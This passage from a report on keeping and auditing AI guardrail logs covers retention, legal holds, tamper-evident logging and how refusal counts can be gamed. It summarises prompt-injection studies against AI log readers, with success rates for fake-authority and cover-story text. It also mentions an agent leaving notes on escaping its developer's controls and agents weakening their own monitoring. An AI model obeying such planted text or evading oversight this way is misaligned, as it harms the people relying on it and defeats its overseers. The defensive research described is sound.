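| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Same | No text stored for approved customers, except in features that save data |

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced the five-year period for people who let the company train on their chats. The company can therefore keep a consenting user's chat about a recipe longer than another user's flagged plan for an attack. The periods serve different purposes, so this isn't necessarily inconsistent, but an investigator can't assume that the most serious material is kept longest.

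The difference between keeping text for two years and scores for seven matters more. Anthropic applies both periods when its automated systems flag a chat as violating its usage policy, even if no person has confirmed the violation. A score can therefore remain for up to five years after the text that produced it is deleted. If the pharmacist's question had gone through such a system, someone in 2031 could find a high self-harm score but no evidence that the user was a clinician.

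It is sensible for Anthropic to want old scores, because they may help it recognise a banned user who comes back after three years. But if a reviewer has cleared a flag, the company should either keep the word "cleared" for as long as it keeps the score or unlink the score from the account when it deletes the text.

### What zero data retention leaves behind

Under zero data retention, providers can still keep some data, and each sets its own exceptions. These commonly cover legal duties and features that need storage, such as saved conversations or batch jobs. In 2025, Anthropic's terms also let it keep safety classifier results for zero-retention customers, even when it didn't store the text that had been classified.

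Anthropic narrowed the arrangement further in 2026. *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* states that from 9 June the company would keep prompts to and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform, including for organisations with zero-retention workspaces. Many businesses had chosen zero retention because their contracts or regulators didn't allow an outside company to hold their text.

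Less than three months later, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) described a compromise in which the monitoring data would sit in cloud storage the customer controls. Until the system was ready, eligible customers would get zero retention on two of the models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

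Anthropic defends the monitoring partly as protection for its customers. Some of the misuse it has seen came from people who had stolen a business's credentials, and it says such theft is hard to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour. This argument is strong, given that the hacktivist used other people's keys for a month. Without stored text, the victim might struggle to show that someone else had sent the requests.

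*Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article from before the announcement, argues that a copy kept in the customer's cloud is still compulsory. The move helps a law firm worried about a breach at Anthropic, but it may help very little if the firm's concern is that an opponent in court might demand its prompts, because the firm now holds them itself.

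Moving the copy also changes whom an investigator has to ask. A customer whose key was stolen will probably hand over the records gladly, but a customer who is the suspect now holds the main evidence.

### The Justice Department's questions

On 3 December 2026, US Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memo on how federal prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Under the memo, prosecutors should ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of the instructions, decisions, warnings and actions of the people involved, and of what the system did (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*).

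The memo gives zero data retention as an example of a choice that prosecutors should examine. Under the memo, they should ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks of the use, and whether the company kept other evidence. They should also ask whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

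*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the memo's statement that it "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure. The memo can still affect companies indirectly, because prosecutors already consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to bring charges and what settlement to offer. A company that can't show what its agent did has less to offer in its defence. Under the memo, prosecutors may also give credit to a sensible programme even if it failed to prevent the misconduct.

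The conflict with zero retention is real but limited, because the promise binds only the provider and the customer can still keep its own guardrail records. A hospital could choose zero retention to protect its patients' privacy, store its own guardrails' decisions, and be able to explain its choice to a prosecutor. A company would find it hard to justify choosing zero retention for an agent with access to its bank account if it kept no records itself. Robinson lists the treatment of retention choices made to comply with privacy laws as an issue to watch.

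However, the customer can keep only what it receives, and Anthropic's response to a blocked request includes no score or threshold. If the provider also stores nothing, nobody can reconstruct the decision. Providers could return the score and threshold, but an attacker could use them to adjust a prompt until it passed. Sending them to the customer's audit log instead of the application would let investigators see them without revealing them to the user.

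### Who can demand records, and when deletion has to stop

Users in Europe can ask for copies of their own data, and regulators can demand information from the companies they supervise. In a US civil case, each side can require the other to produce relevant records, including records about people uninvolved in the dispute. A police preservation request under the Stored Communications Act lasts 90 days, and the police can renew it for another 90. However, the judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases was not persuaded that the Act covers ChatGPT.

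A legal hold is a duty to stop deleting records because a lawsuit or investigation may need them. In the US, it begins when a company can reasonably expect litigation, which may be well before anyone files a case. If the company then loses electronic records that it can't replace because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them, a judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The harshest penalties, such as telling a jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable, require proof that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the records. Routine deletion before the duty begins is generally lawful.

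The best-known hold on chatbot records began on 13 May 2025, in the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered conversations that users had deleted and "temporary" chats that OpenAI had promised to remove within 30 days. The publishers had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get round a newspaper's paywall might be especially likely to delete the evidence. OpenAI objected that the order overrode the privacy choices of millions of people who had no part in the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

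The order did not affect customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had no stored logs of their conversations to preserve. A hold can stop a company from deleting records, but it doesn't normally require the company to start keeping them. This is a large part of why businesses want zero retention, and why a prosecutor might be suspicious of it.

OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. The logs already saved remained available to the publishers, and OpenAI still had to preserve the records of certain accounts that the publishers identified.

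In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, after removing details that identified users. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only conversations relevant to the publishers' work, arguing that almost all the rest were irrelevant to the case. Stein upheld the order for the full sample in January 2026. To work out how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles, the publishers also needed the conversations in which it didn't, just as a company needs allowed traffic to estimate how much its guardrail misses.

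The episode looks worse from the user's side. Users had typed questions into a chatbot, some as far back as late 2022, and three years later a court ordered the company to give a sample to opposing lawyers. Redaction and the court's confidentiality rules reduced the privacy risk, but only deleting the records before the legal hold would have removed it.

The Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems, led to a much narrower demand. Fifteen state attorneys general formally told OpenAI to preserve every record of the incident, specifically including any notes the agent had left "for future versions of itself" on how to escape OpenAI's controls. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reported the demand on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach.

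A company that receives a letter from an attorney general will find it almost impossible to claim later that it didn't expect an investigation, even though the letter is not a court order. A company that knowingly destroys records to obstruct an investigation may commit a crime. OpenAI could probably have foreseen legal action by 21 July at the latest, so waiting for the letter before preserving records would have been a mistake.

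An agent may write its notes to a temporary folder or a memory file, which a routine clean-up would delete without touching the guardrail log. A hold therefore has to cover every place the agent could write to. It should also be possible to limit a hold to a single account, incident or date range, so that a company doesn't have to turn off deletion for everyone and keep millions of conversations to save a few hundred.

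### Working out a schedule

Known cases give some idea of how long evidence needs to last. Anthropic found its April 2026 test incident after three months and its January incident after about eight. The Tumbler Ridge shooting happened eight months after OpenAI's review, and British Columbia sued about sixteen months after that review. The conversations in the copyright case were up to three years old when the court ordered OpenAI to produce them.

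Keeping records for thirty days would not have been enough in any of these cases. Six months would have covered one, and two years would have covered all except the oldest copyright material. The list is short and biased because it contains only events that somebody noticed, so the true delays may be longer. Even so, two years looks like a defensible limit for serious matters, and nothing in these cases supports keeping everybody's text for that long.

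The following schedule would suit the general service from the drift example, which received a million requests a month. Sector rules would lengthen some of the retention periods.

| Record | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text of ordinary allowed requests | 30 days | Lets staff save the surrounding conversation if a flag comes later |
| Random sample of allowed text, without account codes | 13 months | Lets staff compare a month with the same month a year before |
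| Text of blocks and flags that a reviewer has cleared or nobody has reviewed | 6 months | Leaves time for complaints |
| Text behind a ban, a police referral or a decision that narrowly went the other way | 2 years | Covers the delays in Tumbler Ridge |
| Metadata of all decisions | 2 years with account codes, then without | Shows evasion and drift |
| Policies, thresholds and classifier versions | 5 years after last use | Matches the AI Office's time limit and the usual one for US federal crimes |

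Two changes would prevent the worst side effects. When a reviewer clears a flag, the company should remove the account code from the flag's metadata after six months, along with the text, so that no unexplained self-harm label stays linked to the account. The company should also pause deletion of a record while a complaint about it is unresolved. The pharmacist complained after two months, but an appeal could easily run past the sixth month.

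Linked logs also have to be kept for matching periods. Robinson (2026) notes in *Microsoft spotlights agent identity preview in a week of government scrutiny* that Microsoft's Entra service, which many businesses use to manage log-ins, keeps sign-in and audit data for seven days on its free tier and 30 on paid ones unless the customer sends it elsewhere. If the hospital investigated the purchasing sub-agent after six weeks, the guardrail record would still show the attempt to send the patient list, but the sign-in log that could show whose access the agent used would be gone. On 5 December, the FBI urged organisations to preserve such logs after intrusions by AI agents, but by the time they act on an intrusion they may have only a few days' worth.

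Investigators would say that this schedule deletes too much. If the company samples 10,000 requests a month, each ordinary request has a 1% chance of being kept beyond 30 days, so the evidence of an incident like Anthropic's from January would almost certainly be lost. State attorneys general investigating a child's death would find that hard to accept. A service could reduce the loss by following Ezell and colleagues' advice to keep complete logs for longer where the danger is greater.

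Privacy advocates would say that it keeps too much. At the March block rate, the company would hold the text of about 35,000 blocked requests at any time if nobody reviewed them, and roughly 30,000 of those would be harmless. The sample would add 130,000 conversations from people who had triggered nothing. A thief, a buyer or, as ChatGPT's users discovered, a plaintiff with an unrelated claim could obtain any of this text. The company can hold fewer blocked requests by reviewing them sooner and deleting the text of obvious mistakes once it has told the user and allowed time to object. It can also sample fewer conversations, but it would then take longer to notice a failing guardrail.

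The law may soon settle part of this question for financial firms. Robinson reports that New York's Department of Financial Services has asked companies whether they can tell a customer's action from an AI agent's, and how they keep evidence that the customer authorised the action. Responses are due by 16 February 2027.

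## Can the records themselves be trusted?

A company can keep a guardrail record for five years and still fail to convince a court, because the company wrote the record and could have changed it. If the pharmacist's complaint reaches a manager who would rather not report another false positive, the manager could edit the score from 0.83 to 0.93 to make a marginal block look like a clear one. An ordinary database may keep no trace of the edit.

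Honest companies can have unreliable records too. Users write part of what goes into the log, and some write with the log's readers in mind. Some events are also never logged.

### Linking each record to the one before

A hash chain makes the manager's edit detectable. With each record, the logging software stores a link, which is a hash of the record and the previous link. In a toy version, the software computes each link by multiplying the previous link by 3, adding 7 times the new score in hundredths, and keeping the last two digits. For the first record, the previous link counts as 0.

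| Record | Score | Calculation | Link | Link after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 3 × 0 + 7 × 83 = 581 | 81 | 51 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 3 × 81 + 7 × 12 = 327 | 27 | 37 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 3 × 27 + 7 × 91 = 718 | 18 | 48 |

Changing the first score to 0.93 changes the first link and every later one. In the toy version, the manager could hide the edit by also changing the second score to 0.82, which brings the second link back to 27. Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, which cover the whole record and have about 10^77 possible results. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second change that cancels out the first.

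But the manager can more easily recalculate all the links. The new chain, 51, 37, 48, is consistent, so an investigator who has only the company's copy can't tell it from the original. Someone who received the original last link, 18, on the night of the block can detect the change, because the chain now ends in 48. A party outside the company, such as an auditor, the hospital or a public time-stamping service, therefore has to hold a copy of the latest link. The link reveals almost nothing about the records behind it, so sharing it doesn't compromise users' privacy.

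The company can still rewrite anything it has logged since the last handover. If it hands over a link every hour, it has at most an hour to falsify the pharmacist's record, and it had no motive to do so until two months later. But hourly handovers are much too infrequent to guard against an agent that can break into a system and erase the evidence in minutes.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) combines a hash chain with a secret key that changes after each entry. The logging machine and a trusted machine start with the same key. The logging machine uses the key to stamp an entry, replaces the key with its hash, and deletes the old one. An intruder who takes over at three o'clock finds only the current key. Since nobody can run a hash backwards, the intruder can't recover the earlier keys or produce valid stamps for anything before three.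 The trusted machine can work out every later key from the first one and check every entry.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that an intruder who takes over a machine controls what it logs from then on. Cryptography also can't stop anyone from deleting entries. It can only ensure that the trusted machine detects the deletion, and only if the logging machine eventually communicates with it. Preventing deletion requires hardware that can't erase what it has written, such as a printer. They cite Cliff Stoll, who attached one to a networked computer for this purpose.

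OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring, so an agent must not control the log of its own actions. The service around the agent should write the log, using credentials that the agent can't access.

### Proving that one record out of a million is genuine

A hash chain is slow to check. To confirm that the pharmacist's record belongs to a chain of a million, the hospital would have to work through the links after it, possibly hundreds of thousands of them. A Merkle tree shortens the proof by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash, the root, is left. With eight records:

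```
H12    = hash(H1, H2)         H34    = hash(H3, H4)
H56    = hash(H5, H6)         H78    = hash(H7, H8)
H1234  = hash(H12, H34)       H5678  = hash(H56, H78)
root   = hash(H1234, H5678)
```

Suppose the hospital holds the root and wants to check record 3. The company sends the record and three hashes (H4, H12 and H5678). The hospital hashes the record to get H3, combines it with H4 to get H34, combines that with H12 to get H1234, and combines that with H5678 to get a root. If this root matches its copy, the hospital knows the record is the one the company logged, without having seen anyone else's record.

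Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings take a log from one record to 1,048,576, so the proof for a log of a million records needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

Crosby and Wallach built a log of this kind for 80 million events in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). Their proof that a given event was in the log took 3 kilobytes, where a classic hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core. The service with a million requests a month averages one every two and a half seconds, so processing time would not prevent it from keeping such a log. Speed is a harder problem for computers that log their own internal activity, and *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster design.

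In their 2009 design, Crosby and Wallach assumed that the organisation keeping the log may be dishonest from the start, whereas Schneier and Kelsey assumed that the logging machine is honest until someone takes it over. The 2009 assumption fits a guardrail provider much better, since the records may be evidence against the provider. Under this design, the provider has to prove on demand that a particular record is in the log and that today's log contains all of yesterday's records unchanged.

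A dishonest provider could still keep two logs, each of which would pass every test, and show one to the hospital and the other to a regulator. The hospital and the regulator would find out only by comparing their copies of the root, so Crosby and Wallach want auditors to exchange roots or the provider to publish them. They also point out that a provider can alter a new event without being caught if it knows that nobody will check that event, so the checks have to be frequent and hard to predict.

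The best-known use of Merkle trees in public oversight is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, sets out the rules in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. Anyone who has seen a log's signed timestamp for a certificate can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the log's operator can't supply that proof, the failure is evidence of a fault or misconduct.

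An AI provider could similarly attach a signed receipt to every block message. The pharmacist would then have evidence of the block that didn't depend on the provider's goodwill.

A company can keep a log that nobody can edit and still meet its duty to delete. If the tree contains only a keyed hash of the question, the company can delete the question itself after six months and the tree can still be verified. Crosby and Wallach also describe a way to remove old entries under an agreed rule and prove that no others were removed. To correct a mistake, the company adds a new record that refers to the old one.

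None of this makes a record true. If the software logs the wrong threshold at 04:12, the tree will faithfully preserve the wrong threshold.

### When users write part of the record

A guardrail record contains the user's own words, or at least points to them. Suppose that a service writes its log as plain text, one line per event, and a user puts a line break in the middle of a question:

```
2026-09-03T04:12:36Z user-27 blocked text=how much is toxic
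2026-09-03T04:13:02Z user-27 cleared by staff-19
```

The second line is part of the question. A person skimming the log would mistake it for a reviewer's decision, and a program that counts lines would count it as one. The hash chain doesn't expose the forgery, because the software logged the forged line in the normal way and gave it a valid link.

The usual defence is a structured format with a separate field for each item, in which the software escapes special characters. It stores the line break as the two characters `\n`, so the whole question stays inside the text field:

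```
{"user": "user-27", "action": "blocked",
 "text": "how much is toxic\n2026-09-03T04:13:02Z user-27 cleared by staff-19"}
```

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes an AI system for investigating break-ins, goes further and separates the service's own fields in every log entry, such as the time and the account, from anything a client supplied. Software that links events should never use the client's data in raw form. Before an AI model reads that data, the system should limit its length, escape it and mark where it begins and ends. The prototype implements only part of this, connecting events using details from the service's own fields alone.

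In a guardrail record, the score, threshold and policy version count as trusted. The prompt, file names, web pages and the arguments of an agent's tool call count as untrusted, because a hidden instruction on a web page may have shaped all of them.

### Burying an event under thousands of others

An attacker who can't alter the log may be able to overwhelm it. *Influence of Logging Frameworks on Bind9* (Schrötter, Signer and Schnor, 2026) tested Fail2Ban, a widely used program that reads a server's log and blocks addresses that send too many requests. The test sent 100,000 requests a second from 255 addresses, which took less than 65 megabits a second on a connection that could carry 100,000. Fail2Ban blocked all the addresses three times, more slowly each time, and then fell too far behind to block them again. When the requests came from about 2,000 addresses, a tenth of the traffic was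 enough to overwhelm it.

The logging also slowed the server. At 900,000 requests a second, the server answered 99.94% of them with logging off and at most 11.79% with any of the three ordinary logging methods. A slowdown that large gives engineers a reason to turn logging off when traffic is heavy, which is when an attacker would want it off. Schrötter and colleagues' design, which passes log entries through shared memory, removed nearly all of the slowdown.

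The server in this test looks up internet addresses, which takes far less computation than generating a chatbot's answer. Few attackers have the resources to send a chatbot 100,000 requests a second. But they don't need to, because reviewers are much easier to overwhelm than software. At five minutes per alarm, a thousand decoys would take reviewers more than 80 hours.

Every log needs a rule for what happens when entries arrive faster than the software can store them. An attacker can hide an action by flooding the log afterwards if the software overwrites the oldest entries, or beforehand if it drops the newest. Schrötter and colleagues mention a stricter option for services that must log everything, which is to turn away any request they can't log. That keeps the log complete but lets an attacker shut out the pharmacist by flooding the service. A limit on each account's requests would reduce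 the problem, since the flooding accounts would hit it first. Whatever the rule, the software should count the entries it loses so that later readers know how many are missing.

A flood can also hide a pattern from software that relies on averages. *NLLog* (2026) describes a tool that finds unusual sessions by averaging over the events in each one, and notes that padding a session with normal-looking events can dilute the signal. The person who asked the writing assistant for a fake bank message had four blocks in six requests, or 67%. Adding 194 harmless requests would lower the share to 2%, but the number of blocks would still be four, so an alarm should track both.

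Random samples have the same weakness. Suppose 2,000 ordinary requests arrive in an hour, along with 98,000 from 50 flooding accounts. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 ordinary requests. Rate-aware sampling adjusts for how fast each source sends requests. If the company takes at most ten requests from each flooding account, those accounts fill at most 500 places, leaving the rest for everyone else. As with any uneven sample, the company has to store each request's chance of selection. An attacker with thousands of accounts could get around a per-account limit, so the company may also need limits per payment card or network.

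Finally, an attacker can send misleading traffic for weeks to shift what a company's software treats as normal. This attack, called poisoning, matters wherever a company retrains a guardrail on its own logs. *NLLog* counters it by taking its word statistics from a period known to be clean and then freezing them. A guardrail team could likewise run each retrained classifier on its private test set before using it. But freezing everything is also unsafe, because a classifier that is never retrained becomes less effective against new attacks, as the 2023 jailbreak detector did.

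### Instructions aimed at an AI that reads the log

Companies increasingly use AI models to read their logs, as Anthropic did when it searched its stored test runs. Anyone whose text ends up in the log can then try to address the model reading it.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) planted such text in invented security logs and gave them to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They tested four kinds of planted text against four levels of defence on three tasks: labelling an event, summarising it and recommending a response. Each of the 48 combinations included 120 attacks. Plain commands to ignore earlier instructions never got an attack labelled harmless. False claims of authority, such as a note that seemed to come from an administrator, succeeded 68% of the time without any defence.

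Summaries were the weak point. Text that imitated the end of the log and a final verdict corrupted 96% of undefended summaries and 38% of those in which the model had to choose from prepared wording. Nearly all of the corrupted undefended summaries left out the attack or played it down rather than calling it harmless outright, so a check that looked only for the word "benign" would have missed them.

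Averaged over all tasks and kinds of text, the success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with the strongest one. That defence put each field between tags, told the model that the contents were untrusted data, and restricted its possible answers. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) also includes an instruction to treat log lines as examples and not commands, but describes it as a layer of defence rather than a guarantee.

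The danger grows if the model can act. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models simulated access to a company's cloud systems and asked them to investigate faults, using logs that contained harmful commands disguised as repair instructions. The test software intercepted every command before it could run. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command in 86.2% of trials and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none, although Sonnet issued other risky commands in 19.4%. When Shah told the models to report faults without fixing anything, seven of the eight issued planted commands in less than 2% of trials, but Llama still did so in 30%. An agent can't do this damage if it has no tools for changing anything.

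Shah also ran the planted text through commercial guardrails. Microsoft's guardrail detected 1 of the 32 attacks and Google's detected none, though both detected the same text outside a log. A company therefore can't assume that the guardrail it uses on live prompts will also detect attacks in its logs.

These studies used mostly older models, and newer ones resist planted commands better. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated the security logs of a large technology company and had Google's models decide which alerts an analyst should review. Fixed instructions planted in the logs worked once against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and never against Gemini 4. Plausible excuses, such as a note that the engineering team had authorised the activity, worked much better. An attacking model could write these into any field an attacker could control and try again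 if one failed. Excluding cases that each model dismissed without any planted text, the excuses succeeded against Flash-Lite in 56% of cases within eight tries and against Gemini 4 in 17% within four.

A cover story is harder to defend against than a command, because the model should consider context. The pharmacist's earlier questions about the antidote suggested that a clinician was asking, but someone planning to poison a relative could type the same two questions first. Marking the text as data doesn't help, because the cover story is false data rather than a command.

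The models can also go wrong without an attacker. In Canale's simulation, they removed about 90% of the false alarms but also dismissed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks that earlier stages had caught. They never cited an event that wasn't in the evidence. Pandey and Bhujang recommend making a model cite the fields behind any verdict of "harmless". That helps with checking its work, but accurate citations evidently don't make the verdict right.

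It helped to apply a fixed rule before the model acted. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more went straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if it reported high confidence. Under this rule, Gemini 4 made the final decision on 25 attacks in the first three simulated periods and missed none. In three further periods, it missed 4 of 23. A guardrail team could apply the same principle by, for example, sending every third flag on an account to a person, whatever the AI reviewer concludes.

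### Counting attempts to find missing outcomes

A hash chain can't show that a record was never written. If a provider logs its successful blocks but leaves out the harmful requests it answered, the log will be misleading even though it is intact and authentic.

Kamimura has proposed a partial remedy. Version 04 of Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, dated 24 October, sets out a format in which the service logs every request before any safety check begins. It calls this entry an attempt. Later the service logs exactly one outcome for it: a generation, a refusal or an error. ("Refusal" here includes a block by a separate guardrail.) Since the service commits itself before it knows the result, it can't decide afterwards to log only the requests that went well. The totals must also agree:

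```
attempts = generations + refusals + errors
```

The service sends signed copies of these entries to a separate organisation that runs an append-only log and returns a receipt for each. The draft suggests sending them daily when use is voluntary, within minutes where the law requires records, and within seconds for the highest assurance.

Suppose that an auditor receives these entries for one minute of the drug-information assistant's traffic:

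| Attempt | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 04:12:01 | Generation |
| A2 | 04:12:09 | Refusal |
| A3 | 04:12:36 | None |
| A4 | 04:12:40 | Generation |
| A5 | 04:12:44 | Error |
| A6 | 04:12:58 | Generation |

There are six attempts but only five outcomes, and A3 is the attempt without one. The request may still be waiting for a human reviewer, the software may have crashed, or someone may have withheld the outcome. Under the draft, services should document how long outcomes can take. If this service's documented limit is one hour and A3 still has no outcome the next day, the auditor can ask the company why it is missing.

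The auditor has to match the entries one by one, because the totals can agree by accident. If A4 had two generation entries, there would be six outcomes for six attempts, but A3 would still be missing one. The company could also try to remove A3's attempt, leaving five attempts and five outcomes. The equation would still hold, but the outside log can reveal the removal because its Merkle tree covers the entries the company has already sent.

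If the company never logged A3, the system will not reveal the omission. The draft states that it offers no proof "that no unlogged generation occurred". An earlier version said that logging each attempt first "prevents" selective logging, but version 04 instead describes what this makes detectable. The system also does not protect against a provider that colludes with the organisation running the log.

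Even a complete set of entries wouldn't explain the pharmacist's block. The score and the policy are optional, and there is no field for the threshold. The format forbids storing the prompt and requires a hash instead, but hashes of short questions are vulnerable to the guessing attack described earlier. The format also has no outcome for a request that the guardrail flagged but allowed. When a guardrail stops an answer halfway, the service has to record the result as either a generation or a refusal, though it was partly each.

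### How much weight the proposal deserves

A January 2026 episode involving Grok, xAI's chatbot, motivated Kamimura's draft. According to the draft, Grok generated millions of harmful images while xAI claimed that its moderation was working, and outsiders had no way to check. Kamimura had published version 02 of the draft by 30 January.

The format might have helped somewhat. If xAI had used it honestly, outsiders could have seen how many requests it refused and how many it answered. They couldn't have seen how many of the images were harmful, because the entries contain hashes instead of images. Someone who found a harmful image online could have shown that Grok made it by comparing its hash with the log, but only if xAI had filled in an optional field and nobody had cropped or recompressed the image.

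The document is an individual submission that the IETF has not endorsed and no working group has adopted. It expires in April 2027 unless Kamimura renews it. The IETF did publish SCITT, the general architecture for such logs, in June 2026. Kamimura knows of no outside implementation of the refusal format and reports that no court, regulator or auditor has accepted evidence recorded in it.

Kamimura also has an interest in the draft's success as the founder of the VeritasChain Standards Organization, which publishes its own prototype. According to VeritasChain's announcement of its trading-log protocol, the organisation also certifies users of a related product and has a Japanese company behind it. The format may still be good, and the draft is unusually candid about its weaknesses, but a regulator shouldn't mistake it for an established standard.

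*Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026), another individual submission to the IETF, describes a method that uses test attacks rather than counts of live requests. A company runs a published set of attacks against a fresh copy of its agent system and signs a report called a Refusal Digest. For each attack, the report includes the system's exact refusal, a list of events that would have occurred if the attack had succeeded, and the complete log of the attempt. Anyone can check that none of the listed events is in the log. The report labels any successful attack an "unexpected pass".

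Each run starts from a new seed, a value that determines the identifiers in the log. If a company reuses last month's good result, the old log won't match the new seed. But the company still tests itself, and the report doesn't establish that the copy it tested is the version its customers use. It also doesn't cover anything that happens between runs.

Kamimura's log would include the pharmacist's request but couldn't show whether blocking it was right. A Refusal Digest would have the right answer for every attack in it but wouldn't include the pharmacist's request.

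### What happens when the counts become targets

If a regulator or a newspaper ranks providers by their block counts, providers will have a reason to improve the counts instead of the guardrail. They could do this without reporting any false numbers.

Relabelling is the simplest method. A provider under pressure to block fewer harmless requests can log some blocks as errors. If 1,000 attempts led to 940 generations, 52 refusals and 8 errors, the provider can report 20 refusals and 40 errors instead, and the counts still add up to 1,000. It could also have the guardrail replace the answer with a bland one and log a generation. The platforms that filled the EU's moderation database with vague reasons similarly met a formal requirement while disclosing little.

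A provider that wants to look vigilant can raise its count of blocks by splitting events. If an agent has five tool calls blocked during one harmful task, the provider can count one block or five. Kamimura's rule of one outcome per attempt doesn't settle which count is right, because each tool call can be a separate attempt.

Blocking trivial requests can raise a company's block rate as well as its total. Suppose a guardrail stops 600 of 1,000 harmful requests, or 60%, the September detection rate in the drift example. The company then adds swearing to its list of harms, and the guardrail finds and blocks 9,000 more requests. The company can now truthfully report that it blocks 9,600 of 10,000 harmful requests, or 96%, though it still misses 400 of the original 1,000. A company judged on how many cases it refers to the police could raise that number just as easily by referring weaker cases.

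Fixed definitions make these tricks harder. A regulator could require companies to report figures for each category of harm, with errors listed next to blocks and the number of distinct accounts and tasks next to the number of events. It could also require them to recalculate the previous year's figures whenever they change a definition. A sudden shift from refusals to errors would then be visible, but someone would have to look at individual records to find the reason for it.

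### Checks that don't rely on the provider's word

An auditor can check for missing records by opening ordinary accounts and sending test requests. The auditor chooses requests whose correct outcome is clear from the policy, some harmless and some that the guardrail should block. A few days later, the auditor asks for the matching records. This tests both the guardrail's decisions and the log's completeness.

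If a service fails to log 1% of requests at random, the chance that 300 test requests will include at least one missing record is:

```
1 − 0.99^300 = 0.95
```

If a provider's log loses one request in a thousand, an auditor needs to send about 3,000 test requests for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The tests have to look like normal traffic, because a provider that recognises them can take special care to log them. They also can't detect selective omission, so a provider that left out only one important customer's requests would pass every time.

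Billing records can reveal larger gaps, since companies rarely fail to charge for usage. Suppose a provider billed for a million requests in September but logged only 985,000 attempts. Some of the difference may be innocent. The billing system may have charged twice for retried requests, or its month may end at midnight in California while the log's ends at midnight UTC. The provider should be able to account for most of the 15,000 in this way, and the rest need an explanation.

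The comparison can also fail because billing records are incomplete. Free users don't appear in them, and Anthropic doesn't charge for some of the requests it blocks. The comparison works best for business customers, who have their own invoices and often their own logs, so the provider doesn't control both sides.

Computing records are a cruder check on whether the log is complete. The hours that a provider's chips spent processing requests roughly indicate how much text they produced, but answers vary so much in length that a 1% gap in the log would probably go undetected. Computing records would be more useful for detecting an entire service that bypassed the log.

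An auditor can also choose which records to read, as long as the provider first hands over the root of its Merkle tree and the number of records in it. The auditor then draws random record numbers, and the provider must promptly produce those records, each with its 20 hashes. A provider that chose the sample could leave out embarrassing cases, and one that knew the record numbers before handing over the root could alter those records first.

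The hashes can show that a record hasn't changed since the handover, but not that the provider labelled it honestly, so the auditor also has to read the text and judge whether an "error" was really a block. Of these checks, only reading the text would catch relabelling, but it is also the most intrusive because the auditor sees what strangers typed. If a customer has zero data retention, there may be no text to read, in which case the auditor can confirm that the provider logged a decision but not that the decision was right.

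## What should pass from the records into an incident report?

The company usually decides what outsiders read in an incident report, whereas an auditor who draws records at random makes that choice. An incident report covers an event that somebody has judged serious enough to tell others about, while a guardrail record describes a single decision and normally stays inside the company, which may write a million of them a month. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body and distinguishes it from information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments.

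### From the log to the regulator

In the hospital example, a guardrail stopped the purchasing sub-agent from sending the ward's patient list to a supplier, but four seconds later the sub-agent pasted the names into an order form. The guardrail allowed this second call, so nothing in the log marks the leak as a problem. The hospital may first hear of it from a clerk at the supplier.

After someone detects the event, staff triage it by deciding whether it fits any reporting scheme's definition of an incident. They preserve the evidence by stopping deletion and copying the agent's memory. They reconstruct what happened by linking the two calls and tracing both to the hidden text on the web page. Then they redact the draft report, for instance by replacing 40 names with the number 40, and submit it.

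Records need to be preserved before anyone decides whether the event qualifies as a reportable incident. If lawyers take five weeks to decide, a 30-day deletion rule may already have removed the surrounding conversation. An investigation can also destroy evidence. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must inform the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that wants to patch the sub-agent the same evening should at least keep a working copy of the version that failed.

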